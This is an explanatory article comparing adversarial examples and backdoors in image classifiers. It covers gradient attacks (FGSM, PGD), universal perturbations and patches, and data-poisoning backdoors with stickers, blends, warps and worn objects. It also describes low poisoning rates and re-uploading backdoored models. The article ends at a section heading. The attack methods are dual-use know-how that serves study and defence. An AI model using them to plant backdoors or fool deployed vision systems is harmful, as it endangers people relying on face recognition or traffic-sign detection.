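# Visual Backdoors and Adversarial Examples in Computer Vision: How They Differ and How Each Is Defended Against

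## What is an adversarial example, and what is a backdoor?

Adversarial examples and backdoors are two ways of making a computer vision model give a wrong output. A computer vision model is a program that takes an image and returns something about it, such as the kind of object it shows or whose face is in it. A training procedure, rather than a programmer, sets the model's rules by adjusting millions of internal numbers, called weights, until the outputs on a large set of labelled images are mostly correct. Nobody can read the weights the way they would read ordinary program code, so users judge a model by testing it on images, and it may behave quite differently on images they haven't tested.

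An adversarial example is an image that somebody has altered so that a trained model gets it wrong. The alteration is often too faint for a person to see, and the model is usually clean, meaning nobody has tampered with it. A backdoor is a change that an attacker makes to the model itself, so that it behaves normally on ordinary images but gives an output the attacker chose whenever a particular visual cue, the trigger, appears. *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* (2025), a survey, lists stickers, faint patterns blended over the whole image, geometric warps and natural accessories such as glasses among the triggers that attackers have used. Some authors call a backdoor a "trojan" and a backdoored model a "trojaned model".

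Adversarial examples were studied before backdoors. In its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2025) dates early attacks of this kind to 1988, mentions adversarial examples against spam filters from 2004, and credits two groups with independently finding an effective way to compute them for neural networks in 2013. Backdoors in image models followed a few years later. In *BadNets*, Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) trained a street-sign classifier that labelled stop signs as speed limits when they had a special sticker on them. They described adversarial inputs as "bugs in non-malicious models", whereas their own attack added behaviour that honest training would not have produced.

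### The classifier, its loss and its gradient

An image classifier is a function f whose input x is an image written as a list of numbers. A colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels has a red, a green and a blue brightness value at each pixel, which makes 150,528 numbers, here scaled from 0 to 1. The output is a probability for each possible class, and the class with the highest probability is the predicted label. The network computes this output through a series of layers, each of which multiplies the numbers it receives by weights, adds constants, and passes the sums through a simple non-linear function.

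Training requires a measure of how wrong an output is, called the loss. It is written L(θ, x, y), where θ stands for all the weights and y for the correct label. A common choice, the cross-entropy loss, is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the correct class. A probability of 0.9 gives a loss of about 0.1, and a probability of 0.01 gives a loss of about 4.6. Training adjusts the weights to keep the loss small over the whole training set.

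Training finds the weights using the gradient, a list of derivatives, one for each weight. Each derivative gives the rate at which the loss would rise if that weight increased slightly. Training moves every weight a little in the direction that lowers the loss and repeats this many times. The usual measure of success is clean accuracy, the share of unmanipulated images that the trained model labels correctly.

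The calculation that produces these derivatives can also continue back to the pixels. With the weights held fixed, the gradient ∇ₓL gives the direction in which a small change to each of the 150,528 inputs would raise the loss. Most attacks on trained vision models start from this gradient.

### Finding an adversarial example

For an image x with correct label y, an adversarial example is a changed image x + δ that the classifier f gets wrong, so that f(x + δ) ≠ y. The change δ must stay within a perturbation budget, which limits how far the changed image may depart from the original. The usual budget limits the change in each input value to at most ε, written ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε. With ε = 8/255, each brightness value can change by up to 8 of the 255 steps in an ordinary digital image, about 3 per cent of the range. In a targeted attack, f(x + δ) must be one particular wrong class.

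The cap is a rough substitute for requiring that a person would see the same picture. Rotating a photograph by a few degrees changes many pixels by more than the cap allows, but a person would still recognize the object in it. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) used the cap in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, but called fuller notions of perceptual similarity an important direction for later research.

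The simplest way to find δ is the fast gradient sign method, which Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, introduced. The attacker runs the image through the model, computes the loss for the correct label and works back to the gradient at the pixels. Then the attacker throws away the sizes of the derivatives, keeps their signs, and moves every input by the full ε in the direction that raises the loss:

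δ = ε · sign(∇ₓL(θ, x, y))

The attack uses the sign of the gradient because the budget limits each input separately. If the loss were exactly linear around x, moving every input by the full ε in the direction of its gradient's sign would raise the loss as much as any δ within the budget could. The attack takes about as much computation as one training step on one image.

In 2014, Goodfellow and colleagues tried this on MNIST, a set of small greyscale pictures of handwritten digits, with ε = 0.25. A shallow classifier misclassified 99.9 per cent of the digits, and a deeper network 89.4 per cent. The change is plainly visible, but people can still read the digits easily. A much smaller change can be enough on photographs. In one demonstration on ImageNet, a benchmark of photographs in 1,000 classes, an ε of 0.007 changed the label that the GoogLeNet network assigned to a picture.

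A single large step works badly where the loss surface curves, because the gradient computed at the starting point soon becomes inaccurate. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many small steps instead and recomputes the gradient at each one.

1. Start from the original image, or from a random point within the budget around it.
2. Compute the gradient at the current image and move every input by a small amount α in the direction that raises the loss.
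3. Wherever an input now lies more than ε from its original value, set it back to the nearest permitted value. This is the projection.
4. Repeat for a fixed number of steps. A thorough attacker also restarts from other random points and keeps the most damaging result.

In symbols, with Π for the projection, each round computes

xₜ₊₁ = Π( xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓL(θ, xₜ, y)) )

and the fast gradient sign method is the special case of a single step of length ε. For a targeted attack the attacker computes the loss for the wanted class and moves downhill instead.

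The loss of a deep network has many local maxima, so PGD could get stuck at a poor one. Mądry and colleagues tested this by running PGD from 100,000 random starting points around each of five test images. The runs ended at many different local maxima, but the loss was nearly the same at all of them, without outliers. From this they conjectured that no attack relying on gradients alone would do much better than PGD. They acknowledged that the experiment cannot rule out an isolated higher maximum, but PGD has remained the standard tool. *Backdoor Directions in Vision Transformers* (2026), which examines how adversarial perturbations interact with backdoored models, still uses it with a budget of 8/255, taking five steps from ordinary images and fifteen from images that carry the trigger.

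Computing a gradient requires the model's weights. When the attacker has them, the setting is called white-box. This is one example of a threat model, a statement of what the attacker can see and change. In the black-box setting, the attacker can only submit images and see the model's outputs. Attacks are slower in this setting but still possible, and according to NIST, recent methods can evade a classifier with fewer than 1,000 queries. The attacker can also compute the perturbation on a substitute model and hope that it transfers to the target. It often does, since models trained for the same task tend to share weaknesses. Grey-box settings lie in between, for instance when the attacker knows the architecture but not the weights.

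Attackers outside the laboratory often use cruder methods than these. NIST describes a study of a commercial detector of phishing web pages, in which researchers examined 4,600 samples that the image classifier had marked as uncertain and found 100 adversarial examples. The attackers had cropped, masked or blurred images without using optimisation.

### One pattern for many images

PGD computes δ for a particular image. *Universal adversarial perturbations* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues, 2016) showed that a single perturbation can change a model's labels for most images. The algorithm starts with a perturbation v of zero and goes through a collection of images. Whenever x + v still receives the same label as x, the algorithm finds the smallest additional change that moves the image across the nearest class boundary, adds it to v, and scales v back to fit the budget. It repeats this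 process over the collection until v changes the labels of enough images.

The resulting perturbations were computed from 10,000 training images and changed each pixel by at most 10 brightness steps out of 255. They changed the label of between 77.8 and 93.7 per cent of 50,000 new ImageNet photographs, depending on which of six networks was attacked. A perturbation computed from only 500 images, fewer than one per class, still fooled one of the networks on more than 30 per cent of new photographs. Perturbations computed for one network also worked on others. One computed for VGG-19 changed between 53.6 and 73.5 per cent of labels on the other five. All six networks date from 2016 or before, so these percentages don't describe current networks.

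The attacker in this experiment chose neither the pattern's appearance nor the labels the fooled images received. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues found afterwards that most of these images had been assigned to a handful of dominant classes. They suspected that these classes take up large regions of the space of possible images.

An adversarial patch is a visible addition to a scene that lets an attacker control the label a classifier gives. In *Adversarial Patch*, Brown, Mané and colleagues (2017) allowed the change to be noticeable but confined it to one area, where every pixel could take any value. They optimised the patch by gradient steps. At each step, they pasted it onto random training images at a random position, size and angle, then adjusted it to raise the average log-probability of the target class, the label the attacker wants. Averaging over backgrounds and positions makes the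 patch work across different scenes, because a patch that worked in only one setting would score poorly.

In the best-known demonstration by Brown and colleagues, the VGG16 network labelled a photograph of a banana on a table "banana" with 97 per cent confidence. When they placed a printed patch beside the banana, the network labelled the scene "toaster" with 99 per cent confidence. A pasted-in picture of a real toaster, used as a control, was much less effective than the patch. Their explanation was that a photograph may contain several objects but has only one correct label, so networks learn to detect the most salient one, and an optimised patch can be more salient to a network than any real object. They also made some patches using four networks and tested them on a fifth that the procedure could not access. These patches worked too, but they had to be larger. On an independent phone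 app, the effect was weak unless the patch filled a good part of the frame.

### Backdoors

For a backdoor the attacker starts from the pattern and changes the model to fit it. Write f* for the model that the victim ends up with, T(x) for the image x with the trigger added, and t for the target class. The model has a backdoor if

- f*(x) = y for ordinary images x with correct label y, as often as for a comparable clean model, and
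- f*(T(x)) = t for almost every x, whatever x shows.

*Blind Backdoors in Deep Learning Models* (Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov, 2020) describes a backdoored model as performing two tasks with one set of weights. The model performs its main task unless the trigger is present, in which case it performs the attacker's task. Because both tasks use the same output labels, they conflict on triggered images, so these images must be rare in normal use.

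The first condition allows the model to pass the user's checks. In the threat model of Gu and colleagues, a user outsources training to a company or downloads a ready-made model, then measures its accuracy on images the supplier has never seen. The user rejects the model if its accuracy falls below an agreed figure. A backdoored model meets that figure because none of the test images contains the trigger. The supplier may do anything to the training procedure, including writing the weights by hand, but cannot change the architecture the user has specified. Other attackers can only insert altered images into the training data.

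Two numbers describe how well a backdoor works. *LoRA as Oracle* (2026) gives the usual definitions, in which attack success rate is the fraction of triggered test images that the model assigns to the target class, and clean accuracy shows whether the backdoor has damaged normal performance. Both are needed, because a broken model that labels every picture "speed limit" has an attack success rate of 100 per cent if that is the target class, yet it obviously fails on ordinary images. Attack success rates are also not comparable with the fooling rates of Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues, who counted any change of label as a success, because it is harder to produce one chosen label out of a thousand.

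The words "almost every x" cover the most common case, but not all cases. IARPA, the US intelligence research agency, ran a programme called TrojAI on detecting backdoors. The programme's final report, *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), describes triggers that work on only one source class. A coloured polygon might make the model label class 2 images as class 3, for example, without affecting any other class. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov also allow for semantic triggers, which are features that occur in unaltered pictures, such as a car in a rare colour. With a semantic trigger, the attacker doesn't have to alter any images once the model is in use. For every other kind, the attacker needs access twice, first to the model or its training data and later to the scene or the image file.

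A related attack, poisoning without a trigger, corrupts the training data to lower the model's overall accuracy. A user can notice it from poor test results.

### A linear example

An invented example shows why an adversarial attack can work without changing a model's weights, while a backdoor with a small trigger cannot. Suppose a classifier only multiplies each of its 150,528 inputs by a weight and adds up the products. A total above zero means "stop sign" and one below zero means "speed limit". Some weights are positive and others negative, and their average absolute value is 0.001. A typical picture scores about 3 above or below zero.

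Now let an attacker change every input by 8/255, upwards where the weight is positive and downwards where it is negative. All the small contributions add up in the same direction, and the score moves by

150,528 × 0.001 × 8/255 ≈ 4.7

which is enough to flip the label of a typical picture. Goodfellow and colleagues gave the general form: the score moves by ε·m·n, for n inputs with weights of average size m. The budget ε does not grow with the number of inputs, but the effect on the score does. Choosing the right direction for each input is essential. If the attacker tossed a coin for each one, most of the contributions would cancel and the score would typically move by about 0.012, nearly 400 times less.

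Next, the attacker tries a coloured patch of 4 by 4 pixels in a corner, which covers 48 inputs. Even if each input changes by the full range from 0 to 1, the score moves by at most 48 × 0.001, or about 0.05, and no label changes. For the patch to move the score by 5, those 48 weights must each be about 0.1, a hundred times their ordinary size. Nothing in normal training pushes them to that size, so someone has to raise them, either by training on pictures that contain the patch or by editing the weights directly.

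The two weaknesses barely affect each other in this model. Setting the backdoor's 48 weights increases the effect of the spread-out 8/255 change on the score only from 4.7 to 4.9. An adversarial patch has to work with the existing weights. Even if it changed each input by the full range, it would need to cover 5,000 inputs to move the score by 5. That is a square of about 41 by 41 pixels, or 3 per cent of the picture, and its colours would have to match the signs of the weights underneath.

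Goodfellow and colleagues tested a linear classifier that told handwritten 3s from 7s with an error rate of 1.6 per cent. After a fast gradient sign attack with ε = 0.25, it got 99 per cent of the digits wrong. The researchers argued that deep networks fail for the same reason, being too linear near any given image. That explanation has not held up exactly. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) followed networks along the line from an image to its adversarial version and found that the line crosses many separate linear pieces, more than lines in random directions tend to cross. The way many small changes add up still explains why high-dimensional inputs are easy to attack, but it does not fully describe what a deep network does between the original image and the adversarial one.

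The example is also too simple to make a good backdoor. In a linear model, the 48 enlarged weights act on every picture, so a bright patch of sky in that corner could change the score. A deep network can contain a unit that stays at zero until the whole pattern is present, so the attacker can preserve accuracy on clean pictures.

### Where the two attacks meet

Wu, Zhu and colleagues (2023), in *Attacks in Adversarial Machine Learning*, write all these attacks as one optimisation problem with two unknowns, the input and the model's weights. The attacker wants the changes to be inconspicuous, ordinary images to keep their correct labels, and manipulated images to get wrong ones. An attacker making an adversarial example can change only the input, while one planting a backdoor can also change the weights. Most of the practical differences between the two follow from this.

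| | Adversarial example for one image | Universal perturbation or adversarial patch | Backdoor |
|---|---|---|---|
| When the attacker acts | After training | After training | Before the victim uses the model, and usually again in use, to show the trigger |
| Access needed | The weights, or queries, or a similar model | The same, plus a sample of typical images | Training data, training code or the weights |
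| Who chooses the pattern | The optimisation, guided by the model | The optimisation; the attacker may set the shape or a disguise | The attacker |
| New pattern for each image? | Yes | No | No, for a fixed trigger |
| New pattern for each model? | Usually, though some transfer | Usually, though some transfer | No, but the attacker must alter each model |
| Where the fault is | In the input | In the input | In the weights; the trigger in the input activates it |

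Universal perturbations and adversarial patches match other adversarial examples in their timing and the access they require, and they also leave the model's weights unchanged. In use they resemble backdoor triggers, because a person can print the pattern once, hand it to others and apply it to pictures that nobody has seen before. Gao, Doan and colleagues (2020), in *Backdoor Attacks and Countermeasures on Deep Learning*, call the universal patch a "ghost" backdoor for this reason. They name two remaining differences. The attacker can choose any trigger, but the model determines what the universal patch looks like. Triggers also usually succeed much more often, especially when the attacker wants one particular label.

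Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov argue, against much of the earlier work, that a pixel-pattern backdoor has the same effect as an adversarial patch computed after training, but in a "strictly inferior threat model", since the attacker must change the model and not merely observe it. In return, the attacker can use a smaller pattern and choose it more freely. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov planted a single-pixel backdoor in an ImageNet model, and other backdoors that switch a model to a different task, such as from counting faces to recognising particular people. "Strictly" seems too strong, however, because someone who contributes pictures to a public training set needs no access to the finished model, not even to query it, and that position may be easier to reach.

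Because of this resemblance, a clean model can meet both conditions for a backdoor. If T pastes an effective adversarial patch onto an image, the model is right on ordinary images and gives the target class on almost every T(x), although nobody has tampered with it. Gu and colleagues exclude this case by also requiring that an honestly trained model give a different answer on the triggered image. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov do the same when they describe the classic pixel-pattern backdoor. The comparison works in principle, but someone who has just downloaded a model rarely has an honestly trained version to compare it with.

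TrojAI ran into this difficulty in practice. A strong misclassification with a patch present could come from a planted trigger or an adversarial example, and Reese and colleagues report that the two look very similar from outside. The organisers therefore made their test models as robust against adversarial examples as they reasonably could, so that planted triggers would stand out. Real suppliers of models don't have to do this, and clean models can also have natural triggers, which are fixed changes that work like a planted trigger but that nobody planted.

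Papers draw the line between backdoors and adversarial examples in different places. *Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor* (2026) defines backdoors as training-time attacks that a specific input pattern sets off. This is the common usage, though slightly narrow, since an attacker can also edit the weights after training. The 2025 survey of vision backdoors lists triggers that the attacker applies "only at inference", when the model is already in use, as a separate way of injecting a backdoor, and its example is triggers that adapt to each image. *Everyone's a little bit racist* (2026) objects that such adaptive triggers still depend on something installed during training. It then uses "backdoor" more broadly itself, for a fixed transformation of the input that exploits biases already present in an unmodified model. Under the definition that compares a model with its honestly trained twin,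 that attack belongs with universal perturbations, because it works on an honestly trained model and a defender has nothing to remove from the weights except the bias that training put there.

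## How does a visual trigger get into a model?

Most backdoors that researchers have studied enter a vision model through its training data. The attacker adds the trigger to some training images, changes their labels to the target class and lets training run as usual. This is called data poisoning, and the poisoning rate is the share of the training set that the attacker altered.

### The BadNets experiments

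In 2017 Gu and colleagues began with MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits. One of their triggers was a single bright pixel in the bottom right corner, which is dark in all ordinary MNIST images. They tested all 90 pairings of a true digit with a different target digit. Even in the worst case, only 0.09 per cent of triggered images failed to get the attacker's label, and the error rate on clean digits never rose by more than 0.17 percentage points. In a variant, the trigger made the model add one to the digit, so that a 3 became a 4, and this worked on more than 99 per cent of triggered images. The model still has to recognise the digit to add one to it, so a trigger need not make the model ignore the rest of the image.

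The traffic-sign experiment used a detector that finds signs in road scenes and sorts them into stop signs, speed limits and warnings. The training set had 8,612 images. Gu and colleagues pasted a picture about the size of a Post-it note onto some of the signs and relabelled the altered stop signs as speed limits. They built three models, each with a different trigger. The models labelled triggered stop signs as speed limits 90.3 per cent of the time with a yellow square, 94.2 per cent with a bomb and 93.7 per cent with a flower.

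The three backdoored models averaged 89.3, 87.1 and 90.2 per cent accuracy on clean images, against 90.0 for a detector trained without a backdoor. These averages would probably have satisfied a buyer. A buyer who checked each class separately might have become suspicious, because accuracy on speed-limit signs fell from 88.3 to 76.3 per cent in the model with the bomb trigger. Gu and colleagues also stuck a real yellow Post-it note on a stop sign near their office and photographed it. The model with the square trigger classified it as a speed-limit sign with 95 per cent confidence, although the training images contained only digitally pasted squares.

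They then tested whether a backdoor survives transfer learning, in which a user takes a network trained for one task and retrains part of it for another. In the experiment, a user downloads the backdoored US sign detector, keeps the layers that extract visual features, and retrains the last three layers on clean pictures of Swedish signs. The resulting model correctly classified 74.9 per cent of clean Swedish signs and 61.6 per cent of triggered ones. A model retrained from a US detector without a backdoor scored 72.7 and 70.2 per cent. The trigger therefore lowered accuracy by about 13 percentage points in the first model and less than 3 in the second.

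The effect is much weaker than before, and Gu and colleagues measured only the lost accuracy, not whether an attacker could still choose the label. They strengthened the effect by increasing the weights that feed the units responding to the trigger. Multiplying these weights by 20 reduced accuracy to 45.1 per cent on triggered signs and 68.3 per cent on clean signs. Their headline result, a 25 per cent drop, comes from this strengthened version.

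### Why training learns the trigger

Training on poisoned data minimises a sum of two parts, which Wenger, Passanati and colleagues (2020), in *Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Learning Systems in the Physical World*, write out separately. In the notation used above it is

Σ L(θ, xᵢ, yᵢ) + Σ L(θ, T(xⱼ), t)

where the first sum runs over the clean images and the second over the poisoned ones. The training procedure makes no distinction between them. It lowers the total by whatever change to the weights does so fastest.

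A few poisoned images can have a large effect on training. Suppose, hypothetically, that one training image in a hundred is poisoned and the model hasn't yet learned to use the trigger. It gives the target class a probability of 0.01 on each poisoned image, a loss of about 4.6. If the average loss on clean images has fallen to 0.05, the poisoned images account for nearly half of the total loss. The model could reduce this loss by memorising each poisoned image separately, but it is easier to link the target class to the trigger, which all the poisoned images share. This barely raises the loss on clean images, because the trigger doesn't appear in them.

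The person training a model is unlikely to notice a backdoor. Wenger and colleagues found that the loss on clean images changed in nearly the same way during training with and without a backdoor, and that models also learned the trigger at the learning rates that suited the clean data.

An experiment in *Clean-Label Backdoor Attacks*, by Turner, Tsipras and Mądry, supports this account of the shortcut. They used CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 small training photographs in ten classes, and put the trigger only on images that already belonged to the target class, so every label stayed correct. The attack mostly failed. Even when a quarter of the target class carried the trigger, the attack's success rate passed 50 per cent for only one of the ten classes. The model can learn to recognise a correctly labelled aeroplane from the aeroplane itself, so it learns little from the pattern in the corner.

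### Poisoned images with correct labels

Attackers have a reason to label poisoned images correctly, because anyone who opens the file can see that a stop sign labelled "speed limit" is wrong. Turner and colleagues trained a classifier on 1,024 trusted images and used it to check a training set containing 100 poisoned images. They inspected the 300 images to whose labels it gave the lowest probabilities and found more than 20 that were poisoned and plainly mislabelled.

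They made the poisoned pictures harder for a network to recognise. Before adding the trigger, they ran PGD on each picture against a separate, already trained model. A person still sees an aeroplane, but the features that a network relies on now suggest a different class. The trigger becomes the most useful clue to the label "airplane", so the network learns to rely on it. With 75 altered aeroplane pictures (1.5 per cent of the class and 0.15 per cent of the whole set), the attack success rate passed 70 per cent at the medium and large perturbation budgets they tried. The same trigger on unperturbed aeroplanes had almost no effect. The largest budgets distorted the pictures visibly, so an attacker has to balance strength against concealment.

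This attack uses an adversarial example to help create a backdoor. The perturbation affects how the model is trained, and once the model is in use, the attacker needs only the trigger.

Turner and colleagues also tried blending aeroplanes into other classes with a generative model, which worked less well. They suggest that blending only blurs the ordinary features, whereas a perturbed picture contains strong evidence for a wrong class, which the trigger has to outweigh during training. After training, the trigger can then also outweigh the features of a clear picture of a dog. The effect of adding random noise to the poisoned pictures fits this explanation. A little noise helped the attack, but more weakened it, presumably because a picture without any clear features has nothing for the trigger to outweigh.

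### What the trigger changes in the picture

A sticker trigger replaces the pixels in one small area of an image. A defense that looks for a compact patch can miss other kinds of trigger.

A blended trigger is a second picture laid faintly over the first. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2017), in *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning*, define it as

T(x) = α·k + (1 − α)·x

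where k is the pattern and α sets how strongly it shows. They used a cartoon of Hello Kitty and a sheet of random noise. The value of α need not be the same in training and in use. Chen and colleagues overlaid glasses on the training faces at α = 0.2, which is hard to see, and the backdoor then responded to the same glasses at full strength. Someone who inspects the training data may therefore see far less of the trigger than a camera will see later.

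A warping trigger slightly stretches and bends the image instead of adding a pattern to it. The best-known version is WaNet. *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* describes the distortion as imperceptible and notes that it affects features in many layers of the network at once. WaNet also works on a newer design, the vision transformer, which cuts the image into square tiles and passes information between all of them. In tests by Liu, Qiao and colleagues (2026), reported in *PASTA*, the attack success rate on this design was between 92.4 and 99.8 per cent across four sets of photographs.

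Of all visual triggers, sample-specific ones look most like adversarial examples. The attacker trains a second network to compute a different faint change for each picture. In one version described in the survey, this network hides a short string of bits in the pixels. No two triggered images carry the same pattern, so defenses that search for a common one fail. Unlike an adversarial example, a sample-specific trigger works because the victim's model has learned to respond to the changes this particular network makes.

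A trigger can also be a change in the colour of the entire image. For the TrojAI programme, Reese and colleagues built models that responded to changes such as a sepia tone, which they nicknamed "instagram-triggers". Other attacks have used reflections like those from a window in a photograph, make-up on faces, or energy added at selected spatial frequencies.

With a semantic trigger, such as a piece of clothing, the attacker does not have to edit the training pictures either. In the simplest version, the attacker only has to find suitable pictures and relabel them. According to the survey, researchers have built tools that search large photo collections for objects that appear across many classes and could serve as triggers. The survey also notes that the better a blended or per-image trigger is hidden, the more easily cropping, rescaling or a poor camera destroys it.

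### Triggers that depend on class, place or colour

The TrojAI organisers started from synthetic images of a traffic sign in front of a street scene. To tie the coloured polygon trigger to one source class, they also put it on signs of other classes and left those labels correct. The polygon alone therefore does not predict the target class, so the model has to learn the combination of polygon and source class.

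The same principle allows triggers that work only in a certain place or colour. One example works only at the bottom left of the sign, and another only when the polygon is red. The organisers put up to four triggers in one model, each with its own source and target. They also gave some classes two possible targets, depending on which polygon appeared. A defender therefore learns little from testing a suspicious pattern on a few random pictures, because the pictures may show the wrong class or the pattern may be in the wrong spot.

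Object detectors, which draw a box around each object they recognise, give the attacker more choices. A trigger can delete a box, add a false one, move one or change its label. In one TrojAI example, a patch on a zebra makes the detector miss that animal while it still finds the rest of the herd. Other triggers, placed in the background, affect every object of a class.

Some triggers work only in certain positions, even though the attacker didn't intend this. Liu and colleagues trained a small convolutional network, the older type of vision network, which scans an image with local filters. During training they always put a 3-by-3-pixel patch in the same place, then they tested it in all 900 possible positions. The patch worked in its training position but failed a few pixels away. Its average success rate over all positions was around 10 per cent, about what chance would give with ten classes.

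Liu and colleagues trained a vision transformer with a trigger patch at the centre of the picture. The patch worked on average in 79.8 per cent of positions when it was added faintly to the picture, and in 99.3 per cent when it replaced the pixels. They attribute the difference to the exchange of information between tiles. But a patch does not always work across positions in a transformer. In their later comparison, a BadNets-style patch had an average success rate of only 1 to 15 per cent across positions. Their stronger attack varied the trigger's position during training, and the trigger then worked in any tile more than 97 per cent of the time.

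### Everyday objects as triggers

A digital trigger is useful only to someone who can alter the image file. Wenger and colleagues tested whether a person could activate a backdoor by wearing something. They took 3,205 photographs of ten volunteers with and without seven ordinary objects, then retrained the last two layers of three face-recognition networks on poisoned sets of these pictures. The table shows the attack success rate, followed by the clean accuracy, when a quarter of the training images were poisoned. Without a backdoor, clean accuracy was 99 to 100 per cent.

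| Object | VGG16 | DenseNet | ResNet50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dot stickers | 100 / 98 | 96 / 90 | 98 / 90 |
| Sunglasses | 100 / 100 | 94 / 99 | 100 / 100 |
| Face tattoo, outline | 99 / 99 | 95 / 92 | 99 / 90 |
| Face tattoo, filled in | 99 / 99 | 95 / 93 | 99 / 90 |
| White tape | 98 / 98 | 81 / 94 | 95 / 97 |
| Bandana | 98 / 100 | 98 / 94 | 99 / 100 |
| Earrings | 69 / 92 | 85 / 63 | 58 / 89 |

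Earrings failed on all three networks. They came closest to working on DenseNet, but there they ruined the model's normal performance. White tape was also noticeably weaker on DenseNet. Stickers and tattoos lowered accuracy on ordinary images by between 7 and 10 points on two of the networks. A careful buyer would notice that drop, although Wenger and colleagues describe the effect on ordinary images as negligible.

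A physical trigger apparently has to sit in a part of the image that the network already uses. The size of the earrings doesn't explain their failure, since tattoos about as small worked. Wenger and colleagues made heat maps of the image regions that influenced the network's decision, and these covered the face but not the ears. When they digitally moved the earrings to the middle of the face, the trigger worked 99 per cent of the time. Moving sunglasses off the face cut their success rate from 99 to 81 per cent. The training method may have contributed to this dependence on position, because the earlier layers, which had learned from ordinary faces, were not retrained.

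Two further tests made the attack look more practical. In one, the attacker controlled the pictures of only 10 people out of 75 and chose a target among the other 65. Sunglasses, tattoos and the bandana still succeeded at least 97 per cent of the time, dot stickers 85 per cent and tape 68 per cent. In the other, the attacker had no photographs of people wearing the object, so pasted it in digitally. Real sunglasses and bandanas activated these backdoors about as well as pasted ones. Blurring and compressing the photographs did little to stop the sunglasses or the bandana. All these results come from a small set of mostly well-lit portraits, so success rates at a real entrance could be quite different.

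Glasses also show how the two attacks differ. Earlier researchers made glasses that fool an untampered face-recognition system, but Chen and colleagues point out that each wearer needed a specially crafted pair. With a backdoor, an attacker can choose an ordinary pair from a shop, and anyone who knows which pair it is can wear it. A defender then has to find out which ordinary object is the trigger. Raj, Pal and Arora (2025), in *Identifying Physically Realizable Triggers for Backdoored Face Recognition Networks*, tried to do this for triggers such as green sunglasses or a red hat. Their method had the right object among its five best guesses 74 per cent of the time, compared with 56 per cent for just trying candidates.

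### How many images the attacker has to alter

Published poisoning rates range from a quarter of the training set to one image in ten thousand. Gu and colleagues reported success on MNIST with 10 per cent, but their attacker ran the training and had no reason to limit the number of poisoned images. When Turner and colleagues repeated the attack on CIFAR-10, 75 relabelled images, or 0.15 per cent of the training set, were enough. Chen and colleagues added 57 pictures with sunglasses to about 600,000 photographs of faces and got an attack success rate above 90 per cent. With a pattern blended over the whole image, 115 pictures gave a success rate above 80 per cent.

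The differences between these studies are smaller than the percentages suggest. The clean part of Wenger and colleagues' training set contained only about 430 photographs, so a poisoning rate of 15 to 25 per cent corresponds to roughly 75 to 140 poisoned ones, close to the numbers in the other two studies. The rate for Chen and colleagues looks tiny because their data covered 1,283 people. Each person had about 470 pictures on average, so 57 poisoned pictures would make up about a tenth of the images labelled with the target's name. The number of poisoned images and their share of the target class seem to be more informative than their share of the whole set.

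More recent attacks need far fewer poisoned pictures. In *The Eminence in Shadow*, Feng, Chen and colleagues (2026) poisoned 0.01 per cent of the training set, or five pictures for CIFAR-10. The attack success rate was above 94 per cent in every test on convolutional networks and mostly above 90 per cent on transformers, with a low of 87.4. They optimise the trigger on a substitute network until it maps triggered images of every class close together, in the sparsely populated region between the classes. A handful of labelled examples can then determine which class that region belongs to.

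This efficiency limits the attacker's choice of trigger, because an optimisation now picks the pattern, much as it does for a universal perturbation, and the attacker can no longer use just any sticker. The attack can also reduce clean accuracy. Accuracy hardly changed in most of the CIFAR-10 tests, but on TinyImageNet, a harder set with more classes, the convolutional networks lost between 2.2 and 7.6 percentage points, which is more than the "negligible" loss that Feng and colleagues report.

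Feng and colleagues also list the lowest poisoning rates at which older attacks exceed 90 per cent success: 10 per cent for WaNet, 7 per cent for BadNets and 0.05 per cent for Narcissus, a clean-label attack from 2023. The figure for BadNets is nearly fifty times the 0.15 per cent that Turner and colleagues needed. Part of the gap may arise because Turner and colleagues trained without random flips and crops, which can cut off a pattern in the corner. Such minimum rates apply to a particular experiment and don't establish a safe level of contamination.

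Even the higher figures are not very reassuring for models trained on pictures from the web. Reese and colleagues note that researchers have already shown that data crawled from the web can be poisoned, and that modern training sets are too large for anyone to check every sample. A company that trains its own model on such data can therefore end up with a backdoor even if it never dealt with a dishonest supplier. It is less clear how few poisoned images would be enough at that scale, since the experiments above used training sets of at most several hundred thousand images.

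### Routes that bypass the training data

An attacker can also tamper with a finished model and wait for others to use it. Reese and colleagues describe someone who downloads a popular model from a public platform such as Hugging Face, trains a backdoor into it and uploads it again under a similar name. Liu and colleagues assume a malicious provider who controls the whole training process and publishes the resulting model. Encoders, the general-purpose networks that turn images into features for other models to use, may be the most attractive targets. The 2025 survey cites work in which one compromised encoder passed its backdoor to several classifiers that users had built on it.

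When many parties train a model together, each on its own data, a single participant can send manipulated updates. The survey also covers attackers who split a trigger among several participants so that no single contribution looks unusual.

An attacker can insert a backdoor by editing the model's weights directly, without any training, so checking the training data won't reveal it. Some attacks flip bits in the computer's memory while the model is running, and the survey reports one that needs only a single flipped bit. Reese and colleagues discuss weight editing only for language models, where one method worked with 15 clean examples and their poisoned counterparts.

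The attacker can also build the hidden behaviour into the network's architecture, the arrangement of its layers and connections, without changing the weights. TrojAI left this route out because a buyer can discover it fairly easily. Most models use a well-known published design, so the buyer can compare the delivered network with that design and ask the supplier to explain any difference. The buyer has no such reference for the weights of a newly trained model, because even two training runs without tampering produce different weights when they start from different random values.

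## What does a trigger do inside the network that a perturbation does not?

People often describe a backdoor as a hidden mode that the trigger switches on, and Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov's picture of two tasks sharing one set of weights suggests the same. Taken literally, this means the network processes a triggered image differently from an ordinary one and ignores what the picture shows. A simpler possibility is that the trigger adds one strong piece of evidence for the target class while the network processes the rest of the image as usual. Researchers can investigate this by measuring activations, the numbers a layer's units produce for a given image, and by changing them while the model runs.

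### Backdoor neurons

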